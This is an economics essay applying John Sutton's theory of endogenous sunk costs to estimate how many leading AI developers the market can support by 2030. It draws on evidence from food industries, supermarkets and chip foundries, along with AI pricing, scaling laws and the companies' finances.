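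Sutton later called the highest value of this ratio α. If spending three times as much as the highest-spending rival guarantees a gross profit equal to 30% of market sales, α is at least 0.1, and the largest firm must hold at least 10% of sales. If outspending rivals guarantees no gain, α is zero and the market can fragment without limit.

This guarantee is much weaker than the formula. For example, in the Cournot model with a cost exponent of 5 and a great many small firms, a newcomer gets the best return on its spending by making its product 40% better than theirs. This costs 5.4 times as much and earns about 8.2% of the market, which gives an α of only 0.015. The theorem would therefore allow 65 equal firms in a market where the full model predicts four. A precise forecast such as "four to six developers" depends on the Cournot model's particular assumptions. The robust part of the theory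 only rules out a market of hundreds.

### Tougher competition on price

Cournot firms compete fairly weakly on price. Duvall and Ford represent the weakness of price competition by a number, φ, which equals one in the Cournot case and zero when firms undercut each other until the price falls to the unit cost. With fixed quality, the number of firms becomes √(φS/σ). A market that supports ten Cournot firms supports seven if φ is one half. If φ is zero, it supports only one, because a second firm would start a price war in which neither recovered its set-up cost. So a concentrated market can result from fierce price competition, although regulators often take concentration as a sign of weak competition.

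Firms can avoid a price war by selling products of different quality. In a 1983 paper, Avner Shaked and Sutton modelled customers with different incomes who each buy one unit. The richest buy the best product, and the other firms sell to people with less to spend. Only a limited number of firms can survive, because competition among the best products drives their prices so low that even the poorest customers prefer them to an inferior product sold at cost. Shaked and Sutton called this a natural oligopoly. This result requires that better products cost little more per unit to make, so that most of the expense of quality is up front.

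In a model of this type, a larger market leads to better products without changing the number of firms. Sheldon considers that result narrow because it depends on intense price competition and on how incomes are distributed. One advantage over Sutton's model, in which firms are equal, is that a leader and several followers can coexist. Ellickson describes a related model in which firms enter one after another, and the first chooses the highest quality and earns the most.

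### Separate product lines

The 1991 model treats everything in the industry as one product. Sutton's *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) drops that assumption. Research on one type of product may not improve another, and customers who need one may have no use for the other. A firm that outspends everyone on a single product line then wins only that line's customers, who are a small part of the industry, so α is low.

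An industry could have ten unrelated product lines of equal size, each with a cost exponent of 5. Each line would support four firms. If the same four firms serve all ten lines, each has 25% of the industry. If every line has its own specialists, the industry has 40 firms with 2.5% each. Research spending is the same share of sales in both cases.

α therefore depends on how much research raises what customers will pay and on how closely the product lines are linked. Vahaly, reviewing *Technology and Market Structure*, cites the colour film industry as Sutton's example of a high α. Where α is low, enough low-spending rivals can reduce a big spender's profit until the spending is no longer worthwhile. Researchers cannot measure α directly, so Sutton used the share of an industry's sales that comes from its largest product class as a rough guide to how closely its product lines are linked. Among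 industries that spend heavily on research, those with one dominant product class should be more concentrated, but the product mix should make no difference among industries that spend little.

How far rising sunk costs limit the number of firms depends heavily on where one product line ends and the next begins. Marín Uribe and Siotis (2002), in *Innovation and Market Structure*, tested Sutton's predictions in the chemical industry, using evidence taken directly from industry sources on which products buyers can substitute for one another. A general-purpose AI model that writes, codes and answers questions is closer to a single product line than a chemical company's catalogue is, but specialised models could change that.

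Genetically modified crops may be a case of links becoming stronger. Many small start-ups did the early research in the 1980s. In the 1990s, designing a new crop began to require genes, methods for inserting them and high-quality seed stock, and large companies bought the start-ups that owned these technologies and seeds. Sheldon reports that from 1998 six firms accounted for more than 80% of American trials of such crops. He suggests that this history plausibly fits Sutton's theory but does not formally test the fit.

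### Evidence from food, drink and supermarkets

Sutton tested the predictions of his first book on twenty food and drink industries in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Firms did almost no advertising in six of the industries and advertised heavily in the other fourteen (Fariñas 2009, *El análisis de la estructura de los mercados*). Advertising stands in for quality here because it is an up-front cost that makes customers willing to pay more. If the theory is right, only the six industries with little advertising can split among many small firms in large countries.

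Statistical comparisons of this kind cannot show why a market became concentrated, so Sutton also traced each industry's history. In some countries, salt and sugar began with many producers. Firms cut prices when demand fell, and closures and mergers left a few large companies. Salt and sugar were uniform products, and their plants were expensive for the size of the market, so concentration did not depend on firms competing to spend more on quality. In frozen food, by contrast, many American firms entered from the 1930s, and then advertising budgets escalated. The middle-ranking firms suffered most, and a small group with strong brands took large market shares.

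Countries and industries differ in many ways besides market size, which weakens comparisons between them. Ellickson avoided much of this problem by studying one industry in many American cities. He compared supermarkets, which compete by offering more products in larger stores, with small grocery shops, which compete mainly on location. In 1972, the combined share of the four largest firms averaged 69.5% for supermarkets and 25.4% for grocery shops across 263 metropolitan areas. The more important result is for the largest cities, where the estimated lower bound on this share levelled off above 30% for supermarkets but fell below 10% for grocery shops. The supermarket bound was much the same in 1998 as in 1972.

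Supermarkets also show the escalation that the theory requires. The average store carried 6,900 items in 1964 and 30,000 in 1990, and average store size more than doubled between 1975 and 1998. But rising concentration alone is poor evidence of a race in quality. Between 1919 and 1932, the five largest American grocery chains raised their combined share of sales from 4.2% to 28.8%, mainly through cheaper buying and distribution, while their shops remained much like those of independent grocers.

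The clearest result comes from Ellickson (2007). *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?* divided nearly the whole United States into 51 markets and found that four to six chains took most of the sales in each, regardless of the market's size. Larger markets had more firms in total, but the additional ones were a fringe of low-quality stores. Ellickson's 2005 working paper adds that the limit applied only to firms that had made the large up-front investment in their own distribution networks. In AI, the fringe may matter as much as the leaders, since fast followers could multiply while the number of leading developers stays the same.

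The supermarket evidence supports the claim that the number of leading firms stops growing, but it does not confirm the formula. A count of four to six firms is consistent with any cost exponent from 4.5 to about 10.3, and Ellickson did not measure the exponent separately. One of his findings also counts against Sutton's basic model, in which a firm's best response to a slight improvement in a rival's product is to spend a little less on its own. Ellickson found the opposite. To separate the effect of rivals from local conditions that favour large stores, he predicted the size of rivals' local stores from the size of their stores in other cities. Where the predicted size was 10% larger, a chain's own store was about 2% larger. The basic model assumes that customers' total spending on a product is fixed, and Ellickson could explain the pattern by letting them spend a larger share of their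 income on the product as it improves.

### Chip foundries

Chip manufacturing is a closer parallel to AI because its up-front costs are technological and enormous. A manufacturer must build a new plant for each generation of faster or more efficient chips. Ellickson used chips as a textbook case of endogenous sunk costs because customers value speed and capacity, and a better plant doesn't necessarily raise the cost of each chip.

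*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018, cited in DV Hardware's *Is the era of general purpose computing over?*) reports that the cost of building a leading-edge chip plant rose by 11% a year for 25 years, reaching about $7 billion in 2017. The number of manufacturers at the leading edge fell from 25 in 2002 to four: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. By 2020, WikiChip no longer counted GlobalFoundries, which left three. The latest plants cost $10–20 billion, according to a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, and a single machine for printing the finest circuits costs more than $400 million.

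It is less clear whether the manufacturers chose this escalation or physics required it. A simple calculation gives some idea. At 11% a year, the cost of a plant rose about fivefold between 2002 and 2018. If that were an exogenous set-up cost and the market had not grown, the formula N = √(S/σ) would predict a fall from 25 firms to about eleven. The number actually fell to four. The calculation does not settle the question, because it leaves out the cost of developing each manufacturing process, which may also have risen for everyone.

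The firms that stayed in business without keeping up provide better evidence of choice. Communications of the ACM reports that later foundries mostly followed the leaders instead of trying to match them. This was possible because many customers do not need the newest chips. A firm at the leading edge has less freedom because falling one generation behind can mean losing customers for years, according to ICLE. Yole Group's *Capacity geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* finds that TSMC and Samsung now hold the vast majority of capacity for the most advanced chips, while production of older types is much less concentrated geographically.

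The number of leading firms can stay stable while the firms in the lead change. TSMC began as a follower, copying older and less profitable technologies, and was close to the leading companies by about 2000. In supermarkets, the lower bound on concentration stayed the same for at least 25 years, while the set of dominant chains changed considerably.

### Objections to the bounds approach

Some economists doubt that models of this kind explain anything. Small changes in who moves first or what firms know can alter the result, so a researcher who is free to choose the assumptions can fit a model to any market after the fact. Sutton's reply, as Fariñas summarises it, is to keep only the predictions that hold under every set of assumptions the evidence cannot reasonably rule out. This makes the theory testable, because a large, fragmented market in which outspending rivals is clearly profitable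 would contradict it. Keeping only these predictions also makes the theory less useful for forecasting, as the gap between four firms and 65 showed.

Another objection is that research spending and concentration are only weakly correlated. Sheldon notes that most studies find a positive relationship, but it becomes much weaker once they control for other differences between industries. Other studies find a negative relationship, or one that changes direction as concentration rises. Sutton answered that a lower bound on concentration does not imply a close correlation. An industry that spends heavily on research can remain fragmented if it has many separate product lines, and one that spends little can be concentrated because its plants are expensive. This answer is fair, but it depends heavily on identifying the product lines correctly.

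The assumption that firms are equally good at research is less of a problem for the theory. *A Note on Endogenous Market Structure under Heterogeneous Firms* (Anderson, 2020) derives lower bounds on concentration without it. The assumption is still a problem for the formula, which gives the number of equal firms and so cannot be used to predict how unequal the survivors will be.

A more serious difficulty is that real firms compete repeatedly, while Sutton's firms choose their quality once. The proof of the lower bound assumes that a firm will take any profitable chance to outspend its rivals. *Underinvestment and Market Structure* analyses firms whose investments affect future competition, and finds that they can sometimes hold their spending down because each fears that spending more would set off an escalation. Such a market could stay more fragmented than the theorem allows. This restraint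 is possible when firms can keep their innovations to themselves, but it breaks down when knowledge spreads easily and patents are weak. The last two conditions describe AI fairly well, given how much followers learn from published research and distillation, so tacit restraint is probably not a strong reason to expect more developers.

The model also describes where a market settles but gives little indication of how long that takes. In the basic version with two or more firms, up-front spending can never exceed half of sales, because firms must cover it from their margins. Growing industries regularly exceed that limit. Sheldon reports that American biotechnology companies spent 71.4% of their sales on research between 1996 and 2000, compared with 10.5% in drugs and medicines, and OpenAI's research spending in 2025 was 147% of its revenue. Investors who expect a much larger market can fund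 firms that could not survive on current sales. The many early entrants in frozen food lasted only until the spending race cut into their profits, and some of today's ten near-frontier developers may be in the same position.

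## Estimating the number for AI

To calculate the number of AI developers with Sutton's formula, we need a value for the cost exponent, γ. No published study appears to have estimated one. Korinek and Vipra (2025) come closest, identifying economies of scale and scope that could push the market towards natural monopoly. The firm counts below are therefore illustrative calculations. They include leading developers but not fast followers.

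### What ten times the spending buys

The exponent is easier to judge when restated as a multiple, k. If one developer spends ten times as much as another, k is the factor by which customers will pay more for its model. Up-front cost rises with quality to the power γ, so k^γ = 10 and

γ = 1/log₁₀ k.

The last three columns below assume a very large market with a whole number of equal firms.

| k | γ | N from the formula | Firms that can cover their costs | Gross margin, % | Up-front spending, % of sales |
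|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2 | 50 | 24 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3 | 33 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 4 | 25 | 20 |
| 1.3 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 6 | 17 | 16 |

The market has room for three leading developers if k is below about 2.4, four if k is below about 1.7, and ten only if k is 1.15 or less. At k = 1.15, a developer with ten times the budget has a model worth only 15% more.

Because k compares developers at the same date, revenue growth over time is poor evidence for it. OpenAI spent 2.5 times as much on research in 2025 as in 2024, and its revenue rose 3.5-fold. Taken at face value, those figures imply a k of 25. But revenue also grew because more people found uses for AI, and because better methods let every developer get more from the same spending.

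### Evidence from prices and scaling laws

Prices are more useful, since in Sutton's model a product that is twice as good sells for twice as much. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares the prices of AI models with their training costs and finds that a 1% higher training cost is associated with a price about 0.43% higher. At that rate, a model that costs ten times as much to train has a price about 2.7 times as high, which leaves room for two firms.

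This figure could be wrong in either direction. Larger models cost more to run as well as to train, so part of their higher price covers the cost of running them. But the paper also reports a 63-fold gap in training costs between Chinese developers and their rivals, which it attributes to model design. A cheap but well-designed model makes quality look less dependent on spending than it is. Customers also pay for things that capability tests don't measure. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence.

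*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates demand for capability directly from weekly sales on the model-routing service OpenRouter. At a given price, one standard deviation more capability multiplies a model's share of use by about fifteen. The money value of that extra capability depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, and the paper's estimates of this response differ by a factor of three. At the strongest estimated response, a standard deviation of capability is worth about four times the price.

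The remaining step is to estimate how much capability money buys. Zhang and colleagues find that the frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimates that each year training compute grows fivefold and better methods triple what a given amount of compute achieves. Together these multiply effective compute by 15 a year, so a tenfold larger budget at a single date is worth about ten months of progress. That gives a k of at least 3.3, and room for two firms. If buyers respond less to price, k is higher, and at the weakest estimated response there is room for only one firm.

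These results probably overstate k for the whole market. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and half of its classified traffic is programming, where demand is almost six times as sensitive to capability as it is for trivia questions.

Scaling laws, the measured relationships between training resources and a model's error rate, suggest a lower value. In Hao and Merrill's model, quality rises with the size of the AI model to the power of about 0.3. A larger model needs proportionally more data, so training compute rises with the square of its size. Ten times the compute therefore produces a model 3.2 times as large and 41% better. If customers pay in proportion to quality, k is 1.4 and the market can support five firms.

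| Evidence | k | N from the formula | Room for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and training costs (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Demand for capability (Zhang and colleagues) and rate of progress (Hao and Merrill) | 3.3 or more | 2.6 or less | 1–2 |
| Scaling law, customers pay in proportion to quality (Hao and Merrill) | 1.4 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Scaling law, customers pay in proportion to quality to the power 0.77 (Hao and Merrill) | 1.3 | 6.2 | 6 |

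The scaling-law figures are probably too low because they include only the gain from a bigger training run. Most research compute goes to other work, much of it aimed at finding better methods. A reasonable central guess is a k of about 2, which would leave room for three firms, but the evidence doesn't rule out two or five.

### If quality grows only with the logarithm of spending

The formula assumes that k is the same at every level of spending, which may well be false for AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of training time (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Each tenfold increase in spending then adds a fixed amount to capability.

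Suppose that what customers will pay also rises by a fixed amount each time, from $1 to $2, then to $3 and $4. The multiple k falls from 2 to 1.5 and then to 1.33. As spending grows, γ rises, and the limit on the number of firms disappears.

But it disappears slowly. Putting these values into the conditions for equal firms gives 4.1 firms when customers will pay $2, 5.3 when they will pay $3 and 6.5 when they will pay $4. The market can support about 1.2 more firms for every tenfold rise in each developer's spending, so supporting roughly four more would require a thousandfold rise. In a forecast to 2030, logarithmic returns would add one or two firms.

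The limit still holds if willingness to pay grows exponentially with capability, so that each equal step in capability multiplies what customers will pay by the same factor. The exponential growth in value then offsets the logarithmic growth in capability, and k stays constant. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger claim in an essay that Hao and Merrill quote, writing that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". If he is right, k rises with spending and the market has room for fewer firms over time. Hao and Merrill point out that Altman has an obvious interest in making this claim.

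A little evidence points the other way. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the effect on demand of a one-standard-deviation increase in capability was about a fifth smaller after May 2025 than before, while the response to price did not change. They link the fall to traffic concentrating on a few frontier models that differ little in capability, so the fall may not mean that customers care less about quality.

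Developers' budgets are another possible clue. Hao and Merrill calculate how fast a profit-maximising monopolist would increase its training compute. If willingness to pay rose only with the logarithm of quality, it would do so by at most about 4.1-fold a year, less than the fivefold growth Epoch AI reports. Fivefold growth is profitable only if willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to quality (as quality to the power of about 0.77). If chips stopped improving or developers ran short of training data, fivefold growth would be too fast under any of the paper's assumptions.

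Developers may therefore expect customers to keep paying for quality, or they may be overspending. Competition makes their spending harder to interpret. In Sutton's model, firms spend partly to take customers from one another, which a monopolist has no reason to do. But a developer that shares the market has fewer customers to recover its costs from. *Power Couple?* (2026), which models two developers that choose capability and then price, finds that sharing the market reduces the return on further capability.

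### Amodei's argument for three or four firms

In the same interview, Amodei predicted that AI would have "three, maybe four" firms. He argued that monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, where each user makes the service more valuable to the others, while high entry costs produce a small group of firms. He gave the example of cloud computing, which he said has three or four main companies because it takes so much capital and expertise. An investor who put $100 billion into a newcomer would also be betting that it could match what the existing firms had learned to do, and its entry would reduce the profits it hoped to share.

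He then used Cournot competition to explain why a few firms could stay profitable. Three firms that each act independently and rationally do not compete their margins down to zero. He expected margins to hold up better than in cloud computing, because AI models differ more than cloud services do.

Amodei has a commercial interest in this forecast. Anthropic filed to go public later that year, and investors value a company more highly if they think few rivals can enter. A forecast of several firms rather than one also suits a company that wants to avoid antitrust trouble, and Amodei remarked that his lawyers never want him to say "monopoly".

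The forecast is still plausible. In Sutton's model, room for three or four firms corresponds to a k between about 1.4 and 2.4, which overlaps much of the range consistent with the evidence. But high entry costs alone do not support the forecast. If the cost of entry were fixed at $100 billion a year, the formula N = √(S/σ) would give three firms in a market with $900 billion in annual sales and six in a market with $3.6 trillion. Amodei expects AI revenue to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. For the number of firms to stay at three or four, the cost of competing has to rise with the market, as it does when firms keep raising their spending on quality.

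He said that firms would compete to push up their research budgets, but that diminishing, logarithmic returns would stop them from putting everything into training. Those returns would also slowly make room for more firms, unless customers value capability exponentially.

Another weakness of the cloud comparison is that moving a company's data and software between clouds is slow, whereas Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes switching AI models as a change of configuration. But *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that many large customers depend on one provider because they have built their software and data systems around it, although tools that route requests among several models are making it easier to leave.

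Amodei himself raised the counter-argument that if AI models could build new AI models without much human help, the ability to make them might spread throughout the economy. He thought this was a long way off, and that it would remove barriers to entry in every industry at once.

### Checking the model against margins and budgets

Sutton's model also predicts that a mature AI industry with N equal firms should have gross margins of 1/N, which is 33% for three firms and 25% for four. Up-front spending should take at most about the same share of revenue.

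Actual margins are higher. OpenAI's margin was 43% in 2025, after subtracting the direct cost of serving customers. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026, before the company published its accounts. Zhang and colleagues use a median margin of 73% for models sold to software developers. If these were equal Cournot firms, a margin of 44% would imply 2.3 firms and 73% would imply 1.4. Yet Zhang and colleagues count three developers with more than 5% of paid revenue on OpenRouter.

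A shortage of chips could explain part of the difference. A developer that cannot serve everyone can charge what the most eager customers will pay. Amodei said that developers profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it, because they must order data centres in advance. Margins that come from scarcity should fall when the supply of chips catches up with demand.

Differentiation could have a more lasting effect. If some customers prefer Claude for programming and others prefer Gemini for translation, each developer can charge more without losing all its customers, and the market can support more developers. Differentiation also reduces the reward for outspending rivals. In Zhang and colleagues' demand model, a 1% improvement in capability raises a developer's gross profit by at most about 4%, however many rivals it has, whereas in Sutton's model the gain keeps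 increasing as the number of rivals grows.

The number of firms then becomes extremely sensitive to the cost of improvement. At the rates of progress used above, 1% more capability costs roughly 3% more, and a market with this kind of demand has room for two or three equal firms. If it cost 3.5% more, there would be room for six, and above 4% there would be no limit. The calculation ignores changes in price, and nobody knows the cost precisely enough to choose between these cases. A forecast of three or four firms therefore depends heavily on customers treating the leading models as close substitutes.

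It is unclear how long the models will remain close substitutes. Raman and colleagues use a theoretical model in which developers divide their investment among skills such as mathematics, coding and science. The developers can end up with similar AI models if they are all about equally good at turning investment into each skill, but they can stay different, and in some cases specialise, if each has an advantage in a different skill.

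Research budgets fit the economic model even less well than margins do, since OpenAI spends more on research than it earns in revenue. Amodei explained such losses with a simplified example in which an AI model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion in revenue and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion training the next AI model, so it reports a large loss. If one counts only the first AI model's costs, training takes 25% of its revenue, the share the economic model predicts for four firms.

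Anthropic's recent results are closer to those of a firm in a mature market. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported a projected operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, about 5% of revenue. Sutton's model gives about 7% for three firms and a k of 2. One quarter is weak evidence, particularly when revenue is growing so fast. In *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, thomaaaskirk says Anthropic moved into profit because its revenue grew faster than all its costs, and expects developers to end up competing on price.

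The loss in Anthropic's share prospectus is a poor indicator of the company's margins. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the loss to a rise in the company's share price, which increased the accounting value of notes it had issued to investors. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

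### Paying for quality again and again

Patel objected that developers can earn high margins only while they have one of the best models. He suggested that if a developer stopped training new models, its margins would last about two months.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements mostly support him. After the first few weeks, a typical frontier model loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models take between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely customers regard them as substitutes. Price cuts account for almost none of the loss. Dollar revenue falls less than revenue share because the market is growing.

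These results support an important assumption behind the estimate, that developers compete mainly on quality and that a better model wins customers quickly. They also mean that the sunk cost recurs. A car maker can sell a successful design for years, but an AI developer has to pay for quality again within months, so it is reasonable to treat research as an annual cost in the calculations above.

When a model becomes obsolete, its developer still has the data, methods and computer systems that help it build the next one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 40–50% a year, much more slowly than a single model's revenue share. So a newcomer has to match the accumulated work behind the leaders' latest models as well as what they spent on training them.

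Even an established developer has little time to recover the cost of developing a model. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, in a market growing at the leading developers' recent pace, a model with a gross margin of 60% must reach annualised revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within about a month of launch to repay that cost. Most of their evidence comes from customers who can switch easily, and large companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly.

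### Who could afford the frontier in 2030

Sutton's model assumes that firms can raise the money for any profitable investment. Frontier AI development may require more than some developers can raise, even if the investment would be profitable.

In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) estimates that one frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026. He assumes that the compute used per run grows 2.5-fold a year. If the cost of compute falls by 25% a year, a run would cost $18 billion in 2030. If a shortage of memory chips limits the fall to 10% a year, a run would cost $38 billion.

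Final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of research compute at the companies for which figures exist. If a developer makes one such run a year and those proportions hold, its research compute would cost between $72 billion and $380 billion in 2030. In the model with three firms and a k of 2, up-front spending is 27% of sales, so the three would need combined sales of between $0.8 trillion and $4.2 trillion to pay for their research compute.

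Anthropic might be able to fund the lower end from its own revenue. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $47 billion to $65 billion within months, and that $65 billion was a third of its projection for 2028, which implies a projection of about $195 billion. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion requires revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. If Anthropic spent 27% of that on research, its research budget would be $93–122 billion a year. An $18 billion run would fit easily within that budget, but a $38 billion run would take up to about two-fifths of it.

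Anthropic also has savings. Mowshowitz reports that it has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion left, enough for seven runs at the lower 2030 cost or three at the higher. Its commitments are far larger. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, put them at $518 billion in September, and a month later Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion. On either figure, the company needs its revenue to keep growing.

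Google and Meta can fund AI development with money from their other businesses. Matsuoka reports that Meta planned capital spending of $125–145 billion in 2026, which is several times the cost of an expensive training run in 2030. But not all of that spending is for Meta's own models, and the company is preparing to rent out some of its computing capacity. Zhang and colleagues cite forecasts that the four largest American cloud companies would together spend more than $500 billion in 2026, up from about $325 billion planned for 2025.

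An earlier forecast shows how easy it is to misjudge what these companies can afford. In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, written in about spring 2025, Trevor Chow (tmychow) estimated that a frontier run in 2028 would cost around $19 billion. He started from GPT-4's cost of $63 million and assumed the run would need about 300 times as much physical compute. A data centre used only for training could do about sixteen three-month runs in its four-year life, so it would cost up to 16 times as much as one run, or $304 billion. He halved this to $152 billion for the low end of his range, using xAI's data centre in Atlanta as a cheaper benchmark.

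Chow compared these sums with Microsoft's finances. Paying the lower sum would have taken all the company's cash and a year of free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment. Paying the higher sum would have taken four years of free cash flow on top of the cash, or all its capacity to borrow, which he set at three times its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. He concluded that investors could sustain only a few frontier developers.

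By 2026, two years before Chow's date, Meta's annual capital spending was already close to the bottom of that range. His estimate for the training run itself now looks high, because Matsuoka's growth rates imply $5–8 billion in 2028 and $18 billion only in 2030. Companies could build such large data centres because they also use them to serve paying customers or rent them to others, whereas Chow's calculation assumed that they would recover the cost from training runs alone. The consolidation he expected has not happened so far. At least as many developers were within twelve months of the frontier in September 2026 as a year earlier.

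Chow's doubts still apply to smaller developers. *The Warring States Period* reports that DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in its latest round, Z.ai (Zhipu) $4 billion and Moonshot $2 billion. DeepSeek's money would pay for four or five frontier training runs at 2026 prices, but not even one in 2030. These companies also earn less from each user because they give their models away and other firms sell access to them. Without much more money, they are more likely to remain fast followers than to become leading developers. Alibaba has a large parent business and may be better placed.

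A newcomer would also face higher running costs. Matsuoka estimates that companies with older, paid-off chips can serve a model for less than a third of what it costs a company that buys new chips in 2026. The newcomer's costs are 1.9 times theirs in 2027, and three to four times by 2030. In a Cournot market, three equal firms charge 1.5 times their unit cost, so a newcomer with an equally good model and 1.9 times their costs would lose money on every sale. It could avoid some of this extra cost by renting. SpaceX, for example, leases an entire data centre with more than 200,000 chips to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month.

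Governments are the main exception to these limits, because they do not have to recover their costs from customers. Matsuoka treats state-owned supercomputers as a separate class for this reason. In 2026, China's LineShine system became the world's fastest supercomputer on the standard ranking, using processors and memory made in China. Matsuoka considers it a few years behind American systems for AI, but its memory is not subject to the prices everyone else pays. A government could keep a national developer near the frontier even if the market could not support it, provided the government could also assemble the necessary staff and skills.

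### A range for leading developers

Three to five leading developers in 2030 is a reasonable estimate, though two or six would not be surprising. A k of 2 gives three firms, and the scaling-law estimate gives five. The finances suggest at least three developers could pay for frontier models if total AI revenue reaches about a trillion dollars and the memory shortage eases.

The present market is consistent with this range. *The Inference Bottleneck* counted three major providers to businesses in April 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for AI services at 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to 4.8 firms of equal size, down from 4,558 three years earlier. But the market has changed too much over those years to assume that the number has settled. OpenAI's share alone fell from 65% to 34%.

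The estimate would rise if specialised models began to win customers from general-purpose ones, because each speciality could then support its own leaders. Tougher price competition would lower the estimate, because fewer developers could recover their research costs with lower margins. Silicon Continent argues that open-weight models already limit what the leading developers can charge, since customers can switch to a slightly weaker model if prices rise too far.

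A fall in investment could also reduce the number of developers before the market matures. Matsuoka calculates that the use of AI, measured by the amount of text models process, must roughly double every year for four years to pay for the data centres companies have announced. He gives a 25% probability to a crash in which at least one major developer has to merge or find new owners. Chow's reasoning would then apply more strongly, because investors would have less patience with companies that lose money.

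Political division would raise the total. Sutton's limit applies to each market separately, so if American and Chinese developers could not sell to the same customers, each side could support its own leaders. Matsuoka gives a 12% probability to a scenario in which export controls divide the world this way. If each side had room for two or three leading developers, there would be four to six worldwide.

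## Correcting for cheap imitation and self-reinforcing leads

The estimate of three to five leading developers includes only firms that compete to have the best model. It leaves out fast followers, which a safety agreement would also have to cover. Including them, there were ten developers near the frontier in September 2026. That total could rise if following becomes cheaper, or fall towards the number of leading developers if a lead in AI helps its owner pull further ahead.

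### The natural monopoly debate

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may meet this condition, because training a model costs a lot and each answer costs little. They add that the developer of a popular model collects more data from users, which it can use to improve the model. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that only the very best model is expensive to train, and that a developer willing to be six months late can train an equally good one for much less.

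They give two reasons. First, capability rises only as a small power of training compute, so a developer with far less compute is not far behind. Second, better methods halve the compute that a given capability requires every eight months, by the estimate they use. They point out that if the cost of laying railway track had halved that often in the nineteenth century, a rival could have waited a few years and built a competing line cheaply.

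Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, which cost just over $5 million to train in late 2024 and outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. GPT-4 was 21 months old by then, so the cost of matching its performance had fallen about 5.5-fold a year. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's result for about the same sum.

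The falling cost is the better of the two reasons. Under Hao and Merrill's scaling law, a developer with a tenth of the compute gets a model about 30% worse, and nobody knows how many customers would accept that. Even the falling cost helps a follower less than it would have helped a railway, because a railway could keep using the track it had laid, while a follower has to build a new model every few months to keep up with the frontier.

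Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small compared with the market, citing $1 billion for training and $5 billion for running the models against more than $10 billion in revenue. But OpenAI's research as a whole cost more than its revenue in 2025, and in Sutton's model up-front costs never become small, because firms raise them as sales grow. The essay makes a good case against monopoly but a weak one against natural oligopoly. It describes roughly four firms at the very front and others close behind, which is what a natural oligopoly with a fringe of followers would look like.

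### Running costs and training costs

The best-known figure for falling AI costs is for running models, not training them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI compared the cheapest ways to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) makes clear that this is the cost of running a model, which matters to a developer only after it has a model to run.

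Training needs a separate figure, and the estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it falls between twofold and fiftyfold. Goldstein and Salib use a halving every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year, which is based on models released up to 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about tenfold and a range from twofold to 400-fold, but calls the method unreliable.

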